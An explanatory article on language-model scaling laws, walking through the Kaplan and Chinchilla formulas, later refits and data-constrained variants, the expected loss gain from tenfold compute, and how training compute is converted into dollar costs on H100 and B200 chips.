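# Can scaling laws tell when the next large AI model is worth training, and what do frontier training runs cost?

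## What is a scaling law, and why would a company consult one before a large training run?

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of past training runs to predict how good a language model will be if they train it with more computing power. Language models are programs that produce text piece by piece, and they underlie products like ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build the largest ones use scaling laws for planning because they have to commit the money for a large training run before they can see how good the resulting model is.

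A company with a new data centre may be considering a model that takes five, ten or fifty times the compute of its last one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and it put the compute cost of a run at the frontier, the leading edge of the field, at roughly $500 million. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that a developer often knows its budget in advance, as a number of chips for a length of time, and can typically train such a large model only once. But the developer can afford hundreds of small runs, and a scaling law is a way to learn about the large run from the small ones.

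### How a model is made, and how much arithmetic it takes

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Given some text, the model combines the tokens with its parameters to calculate a probability for each possible next token.

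The first stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Developers measure success by the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability: 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, 2.30 for 10%, 4.61 for 1%. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10, and the model predicts as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

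A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on worked examples and with reinforcement learning (RL), in later stages called post-training. In RL, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

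Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, Kaplan and colleagues gave an approximation that is still in general use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model first multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards from the error at the output to the first layer to find out how to adjust the parameters. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, because the software has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the value that the parameter multiplied.

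The approximation is good enough for planning. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues counted in more detail and got 5.76 × 10²³. The formula omits smaller terms, such as the arithmetic for comparing each token with the ones before it. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

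Inference needs no backward pass, so a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. A model with a quarter of the parameters therefore needs about a quarter of the arithmetic to process each token, which matters a lot to a company with many users.

### A power law in invented numbers

The curve that links compute to loss has this form, provided that the developer divides the compute well between parameters and data:

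L = E + A / C^γ

L is the loss, and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the words so far rarely determine the next word completely. The second term is the reducible loss, where A is a constant that sets the scale and γ is the scaling-law exponent. A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another.

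Suppose the floor is 1.5 and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining reducible loss. These numbers are invented.

| Compute | Loss | Fall since the row above | Reducible loss | Log₁₀ of compute | Log₁₀ of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | – | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1 | −0.097 |
| 100 | 2.140 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 2 | −0.194 |
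| 1,000 | 2.012 | 0.128 | 0.512 | 3 | −0.291 |
| 10,000 | 1.910 | 0.102 | 0.410 | 4 | −0.388 |

On a graph with ordinary scales, the first four points crowd into the left-hand tenth of the page, and the curve seems to drop steeply and then go flat. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the reducible loss falls along a straight line, and each step of 1 to the right lowers the line by 0.097. That slope, without its minus sign, is γ. The total loss would curve instead, because it flattens towards the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor, though they noted that the trends must level off eventually.

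Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^−γ, so the size of the exponent matters greatly to whoever pays for the training. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,300 times the compute when γ is 0.097, but would take only ten times if γ were 0.301. Even with a fixed exponent, each further improvement takes much more compute. The first tenfold step in the table uses 9 extra units of compute and lowers the loss by 0.2, while the last uses 9,000 and lowers it by about 0.1, which is about 2,000 times as much compute per unit of improvement.

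Magic, a company that wants to build coding agents, gives a real example in its update *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained models labeled 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, fitted a scaling law, and extended the curve beyond its largest run. On code the models had not seen, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. Under a pure power law, each drop would be smaller than the one before by the same proportion. The drops here are 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008, and on all three of Magic's test sets the last drop is less than half the one before. The labels may be rounded and a single run proves little, but a company would want to know why the last drop was so small before paying for a larger run.

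### How the curves became a planning tool

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. It depended little on the network's shape, changing only slightly when they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. This was at least as useful to planners as the power laws themselves, because it reduced a design problem with dozens of settings to a few main quantities.

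They also concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model and only a little for more data. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* traces the development of large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. Developers kept enlarging their models while the data stayed near 300 billion tokens, and by 2022 the largest model had 530 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models and reached a different answer. In one of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes with the same compute budget and plotted each model's final loss against its size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small cannot represent enough of the patterns in language, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. They found the best size for each of nine budgets and extended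 the trend to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, and its size made it cheaper to run. They attributed part of their disagreement with the earlier work to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the parameters is and which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all its models, so training on smaller amounts of data gave worse results than it could have. This detail of the small experiments influenced the design of some very expensive models. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged a weakness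 in their own work, which was that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at scales in between.

The Chinchilla curve assumes that the model sees each token once. Lovelace and colleagues later studied what happens when good text runs short and the developer repeats it. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the Chinchilla formula was a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Under their own formula, which includes a penalty for repetition, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, which are tiny by frontier standards, with the same compute. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one (lower is better).

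Even a suitable curve has a margin of error. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from data on 485 models and found that the best predictions typically miss the actual loss by about 4%. Predictions can hardly be much more accurate, since repeating a run from a different random starting point can by itself change the loss by up to 3.5%. A 4% error is small enough to reject a bad design, but it is less clear that it is small enough to justify a tenfold increase in spending, since the last tenfold step in the invented table lowers the total loss by only 5%. Choshen and colleagues also found that developers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training, so a company can still stop a disappointing run, though it will already have used a third of the compute.

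### From compute to profit

For Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, scaling laws are at their core about how to divide precious compute between model size and data. That question takes the budget as given. A company deciding whether a larger run is worth training has to settle the budget itself, and for that it needs a chain of five links:

1. Compute to loss: how far will the extra compute lower the loss?
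2. Loss to capability: what will the model do at the lower loss that it could not do before?
3. Capability to revenue: how much will customers pay for that?
4. Revenue against cost: will the revenue exceed the cost of training the model and running it?
5. Now against later: would the company do better to wait?

The exponent γ describes how quickly loss falls with scale, but it doesn't measure what that fall is worth to a company. Two companies with the same curve could pay the same amount for the same fall in loss, and this could be a bargain for one with a billion users but ruinous for one with ten thousand.

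Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether a lower loss leads to better performance on relevant language tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total does not reveal the particular technologies behind it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is more confident, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is key to understanding the course of AI and proposing perplexity as a common measure for all developers. Yet Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list difficulties that Pachocki's post concedes, including that perplexity is detached from evaluations people can act on and does not account for advances outside pretraining. The second is a large omission for a budget planner, because Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in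 capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which a curve fitted to pretraining loss does not include.

The evidence on revenue is different and concerns customers. Bengio and colleagues report that consumer trust in AI is low on average and that many enterprises struggle to adopt it, and call investment on the present scale "a bet on uncertain returns". If the revenue fails to appear, they expect that companies may sharply cut spending on larger runs, even if loss has kept falling as the scaling law predicted.

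The fifth link arises because training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At a factor of three, a company that waited a year could reach the same loss with a third of the compute, but it would give up a year of sales and perhaps lose its customers to a rival that had not waited. The pace of improvement can also change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted those losses against dates, but Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can work out an exponent from the losses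 or tell how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from better methods.

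## How much improvement does the exponent promise for ten times the compute?

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, according to the best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the runs behind Chinchilla. Total loss would fall by only 1% to 2% in a step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, because nearly all of the remaining loss at that scale is irreducible. The formula's constants are much less certain than their published digits suggest.

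### From two exponents to one

The formula treats a model's loss as the sum of three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A / N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the loss from training on too little text. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, α and β from many runs with different combinations of N and D.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute cannot choose N and D separately, because C = 6ND. Once it has chosen the number of parameters, it can afford D = C / (6N) tokens. Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

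L = E + A · N^−α + B · (6/C)^β · N^β

As N grows, the model-size term shrinks and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA · N^(−α−1) + βB · (6/C)^β · N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At the best allocation, then, the model-size term and the data term keep the same ratio to each other at every budget. Solving for N, and then for D, gives the solutions that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

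N_opt = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, so ten times the compute is best used with about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the same equations that the number of tokens per parameter scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so this ratio hardly changes when α and β are close.

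The last step is to put the best N and D back into the loss. The model-size term contains N raised to −α, and N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the term falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data term falls at exactly the same rate. Their sum is the reducible loss, and therefore:

L − E ∝ C^−γ, with γ = αβ / (α + β)

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the exponent in this form. The exponent is always smaller than both α and β, and about half of either when they are similar, because the developer must split each increase in compute between a larger model and more text.

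### The step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Two sets of constants are in common use, both from the same experiments. One is the original fit. The other comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. The rows below the exponent γ come from putting each set of constants into the equations above.

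| | Original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| γ | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Best model at 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.33 trillion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 1.0 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens |
| Reducible loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| Reducible loss at 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.077 | 0.042 |
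| Fall in reducible loss | 30% | 34% |
| Total loss | 1.799 → 1.767 | 1.880 → 1.859 |
| Fall in total loss | 0.032 (1.8%) | 0.021 (1.1%) |

The refit has the higher exponent but gives the smaller improvement. Its loss floor is higher, so even unlimited compute beyond 10²⁶ FLOP could lower the loss by only 0.063, and ten times the compute would remove a third of that. A company that compared only the exponents, γ, would wrongly expect the larger improvement under the refit.

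When the loss falls by 0.021, from 1.880 to 1.859, the probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 15.3% to 15.6%, on (geometric) average.

These predictions extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit them. The models in the study had at most about 16 billion parameters, and 10²⁶ FLOP is about 33,000 times the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by 0.08, more than twice the improvement that either predicts from the next tenfold increase in compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

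### Why Kaplan's exponent is so much smaller

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. It belongs to a different formula, in which the whole loss falls as a power of compute and there is no E:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a fitted constant. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. Yet this formula predicts a much larger improvement from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP than either Chinchilla fit does. It has no irreducible loss term, so ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 11% at every scale. Its exponent of 0.05 is not comparable to the Chinchilla fits' 0.154 and 0.178, because those describe only the reducible part of the loss.

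Leaving out the floor changes the measured slope. If the reducible loss falls with exponent γ, the total loss falls with a local exponent of γ times the reducible share of the loss. Under the refit, that share drops from 29% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3% at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the local exponent drops from 0.051 to 0.006. So a researcher with small models could measure an exponent close to Kaplan's on a curve that later becomes nearly flat. Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan's result to the missing floor, the small size of the models and the way the team counted parameters.

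The two groups also disagreed about how to spend the compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan's advice was a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tracked down the causes by reproducing Kaplan's procedure and correcting it step by step, in more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. At each step they measured how fast the best model size grows with compute. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

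| Procedure | Power of compute at which the best model size grows |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.835 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning learning rate, batch size and optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 |

The last layer of a model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's team also gave every model the same warm-up, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. The warm-up was so long that small models had to train on extra text to get past it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of data, and the best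 model size seemed to rise steeply with compute. The batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its parameters, was also too large for small models, so they got only a few hundred adjustments in a compute-optimal run.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but correcting the decay lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The final row reaches their value of one half without any decay. Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They simulated Kaplan-sized models from the Chinchilla formula and, like Kaplan's team, left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team had reported after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem, which Porian and colleagues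 found using about a thousand times as much compute.

### How far to trust the fitted constants

The learning-rate schedule still affects the exponent γ, even if it hardly affects the division between parameters and text. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, that the benefit grew with compute, and that the loss appeared to fall faster as a result. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to 0.5 but made little difference to the largest. Badly tuned small runs would therefore make the improvement look steeper than scale alone would produce. A power law with a floor extrapolated well only for the fully tuned runs, where the exponent was about 0.1. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 21% of the reducible loss.

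Calculation errors can also distort a fit. The software Hoffmann's team used stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues traced a second error to rounding. Hoffmann's paper lists β as 0.28, but the more exact value in its source files is 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, this difference changes the data term by about 13%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the rounded constants give 153 tokens per parameter, the more exact ones give 93, and the refit gives 16. Besiroglu and colleagues put the plausible range at 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for 10²⁶ FLOP and above. Hoffmann's team also reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with compute. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had a little over 400.

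The floor E is the hardest constant to estimate and one of the most important for a large run. Small runs have losses far above the floor, so a high floor with a steep curve can fit them about as well as a low floor with a shallow curve. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the 245 runs out of their main fit, all trained on very little text for their size and with unusually high losses. Including them raises E from 1.82 to 1.89 and β from 0.37 to 0.45. The exponent γ then becomes 0.196, and the forecast improvement from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.021 to 0.016.

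Fits to other collections of text give a similar γ but not always a similar gain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used 54 of Hoffmann's runs on C4, another set of web pages, and required α and β to be equal. Its constants give an E of 1.87, a γ of 0.176 and a gain of 0.021 for the same tenfold step, which is almost exactly the refit's gain. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of up to 600 million parameters on newer text and estimated E at 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6. Their γ is similar, at 0.171, but the gain is 0.035 because, with a lower E, scaling can remove more of the loss.

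The choice of formula also matters, especially when there are few runs to fit. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that adds the model-size and data terms, as Chinchilla's does, and then raises the sum to a fitted power, as Kaplan's does. With a limited set of runs, this law's error on the most distant predictions was 1.57, compared with 9.82 for Chinchilla's. With a fuller set from the same source, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

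In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much scaling curves can differ while still fitting the same small runs. They took four published sets of runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's constants. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit, in the worst case by 180% on the measure it was supposed to minimise. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

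A careful team can still make a good forecast despite this spread. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page from an open model-building project, describes a prediction registered before the project's largest run, of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined the same family of models as one of their four sets. The results are compatible because near the floor a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, so a curve that predicts the loss closely can still give a very inaccurate estimate of the compute needed to reach it.

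At 10²⁶ FLOP, a 0.2% error in predicted loss would be about 0.004, small enough to detect a gain of 0.021. The more typical 4% error that Choshen and colleagues found would be 0.075, more than all the reducible loss left under the refit.

### When fresh text runs out

The derivation assumes that a developer can always get more text to match a larger model. Suppose it has trained the best 10²⁶-FLOP model under the refit, on 16 trillion tokens, and can find no more text of the same quality. With ten times the compute, it could train a model ten times larger, with 10 trillion parameters, on the same tokens. The loss would fall by 0.018, nearly as much as the 0.021 possible with fresh text, but the model would take ten times as much arithmetic per token to run. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.008, compared with 0.014 with fresh text. However large the model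 became, the data term would still add 0.031 to the loss.

The alternative is to keep the model at its size and show it the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* introduced a formula in which each further pass over the text is worth less than the one before, and the total value of repetition approaches a ceiling. Qin and colleagues extended this idea by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with a count of effective tokens:

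D_eff = D + η · D′

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one. In their experiments, η fell with larger models, more fresh text per parameter, and more repeated text. They estimate that the common rule that four passes over the data are safe holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with a Chinchilla-like amount of text. Paraphrases written by another model helped small models but would not help those with about 7 billion parameters or more.

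For the trillion-parameter model in the example, their fitted formula implies that repeating the text can add at most about a fifth to the effective tokens, however often the developer repeats it. In the refit, that addition lowers the loss by about 0.002, a tenth of the gain from a normal tenfold increase in compute. This result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used models of at most 600 million parameters, but it clearly suggests using scarce text to train a larger model.

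Lovelace and colleagues reach the same advice with a different mechanism. In their formula, repeated tokens count in full towards the data term, but repetition also adds a penalty for overfitting, which is the tendency of a model to memorise its training text at the expense of predicting new text. The simplest version is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U · (1 + R))^β + P · R · N / U

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of extra passes, and P a fitted constant. The penalty grows with every pass and is worse for a large model with little text. In the more detailed version, each extra pass does more damage than the one before. Repetition eventually becomes harmful under this penalty, rather than just useless as in the effective-token formula. Above a certain budget, the best plan is therefore to enlarge the model and reduce the number of passes, which is why the larger model with three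 passes beat the smaller one with ten in the test. The penalty also depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training, reduced it by about 70%.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are impressive for how long they have held but show a very poor return on resources. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under Kaplan's law, compute must then grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. He notes that computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that fast. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving the loss again would multiply the compute by another million.

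His figure depends on using the formula without a floor. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the *reducible* loss takes 49 times the compute with the refit and 91 times with the original fit, far less than a million. But no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.88, because the floor is 1.82. Forethought points out that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes and so implies even worse returns than Kaplan's.

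The size of the improvement also depends on whether it is measured in loss or perplexity, neither of which measures how useful a model is. When loss halves from 6 to 3, perplexity falls by a factor of about twenty, from about 400 to 20.

Ord accepts that the benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. He estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and people could plainly see the difference each time. A 70-fold increase removes about half of the reducible loss under either Chinchilla fit. He argues that if revenue rises steeply enough with quality, returns to investment could even increase with scale, which would explain why a few companies each spend as much as they can. Training a larger model could then still be worth the money despite what he calls "poor but predictable scaling".

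Chinchilla scored much higher than Gopher on benchmarks with only a slightly lower loss. The refit puts the difference in loss at 0.026, close to the fall it predicts from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With the original constants, the difference is 0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. The lower loss may not account for the whole improvement, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of text. A similar fall in loss at a much larger scale may also not raise scores as much.

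## How is training compute turned into dollars, and how fast has the cost grown?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. The compute used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, but their cost has grown by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 3.5 because each dollar has bought more computation over time.

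### From FLOP to dollars

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, chips that carry out very many multiplications at once. The usual unit of cost is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour:

Cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Chips often wait for data from memory or other chips, so a run achieves only a share of this peak, called utilisation. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

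The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

10²⁶ / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish this run in 29 days. The same cluster would need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a developer would probably want a bigger cluster as well as a bigger budget. The larger run costs about $1.25 billion more. Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it reaches a loss 0.021 lower, so each hundredth of a point costs about $600 million.

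Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula because companies seldom publish it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the same formula to two Chinese companies, using 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Their figures are for the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. At 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $120 million. At 15% and $3.00, it costs $560 million.

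Each operation costs more in reinforcement learning (RL) because chips run less efficiently while the model generates its attempts. Denain and Wu put utilisation in RL at 5% to 20% in their main text and use 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, a FLOP costs four times as much as in the example above. A budget based on pretraining could be far too low for a model with a long RL stage.

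### What a chip-hour costs in 2026

Until early 2026, $2 an hour was a normal price for an H100 on a one-year contract. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the price range for the middle half of such contracts. That range fell from $2.70–3.40 in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, then rose to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026. H100s for rent without a contract had been sold out since February. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the price rise to demand for Anthropic's Claude, wider use of open models, and newly funded AI companies seeking chips.

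In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure comes from only 36 listings, and a company that needs 69 million chip-hours would negotiate its own contract. Rental prices may also have fallen since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the weeks before its publication late in the year.

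Newer chips cost more per hour but less per operation. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. It rented for $3.68 an hour in SemiAnalysis' index, compared with $2.82 for the H100. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
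| H100 | $2.00 (the example) | 69 million | $139 million | $1.4 billion |
| H100 | $2.74 (rentals, October 2026) | 69 million | $190 million | $1.9 billion |
| H100 | $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | 69 million | $245 million | $2.5 billion |
| H100 | $2.82 (SemiAnalysis index) | 69 million | $196 million | $2.0 billion |
| B200 | $3.68 (SemiAnalysis index) | 31 million | $114 million | $1.1 billion |

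At the index prices, the B200 is 42% cheaper for the same work, and it would remain cheaper even if its utilisation dropped to 24%. Some drop is plausible because it is getting harder to supply chips with data as fast as they can process it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

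### Rent, wear or purchase price

The formula requires a price per chip-hour. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so outsiders have to estimate an hourly price, and their choice of method can change the result by a factor of twenty.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, prefer amortised cost, which charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it. They start from the price of a chip and multiply it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers. A chip that costs $20,000, to take a round number, thus becomes $40,000 of hardware. They assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more performance for the same money:

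Value at the start of the run = purchase cost / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip came out)

Amortised cost ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The factor of 0.32 is the rate at which the value falls at the start of the run. It is a little higher than 28% because the loss slows as the value shrinks. For $40,000 of new hardware, the formula gives $1.47 per chip-hour.

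The owner also pays for electricity. In an estimate for the model Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 draws at most 700 watts, that other hardware multiplies this by 2.03 and cooling and power conversion by another 1.2, and that average use is three quarters of the maximum. The total is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which costs 10 to 26 cents an hour at Epoch's electricity prices. This brings the owner's cost in this example to about $1.60 to $1.70 an hour, somewhat below the $2 rent.

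Renting costs more partly because the price has to cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit. Cottier and colleagues' amortised figures leave out buildings, maintenance and interest on any loan that paid for the chips. They found that estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average. They expect the cloud-based estimates to be too high for most frontier developers, who own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

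Buying the whole cluster costs far more than either figure, because a run lasts for only a small part of the hardware's life. A 90-day run uses up about 8% of the value of new hardware. The comparison below shows each method's result for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The rental figure is a rough estimate based on the average ratio of two.

| What the estimate counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
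| Hardware wear and electricity, final run only | $40 million |
| Cloud rent, final run only | about $80 million |
| Hardware wear, including experiments and other development work | $90 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

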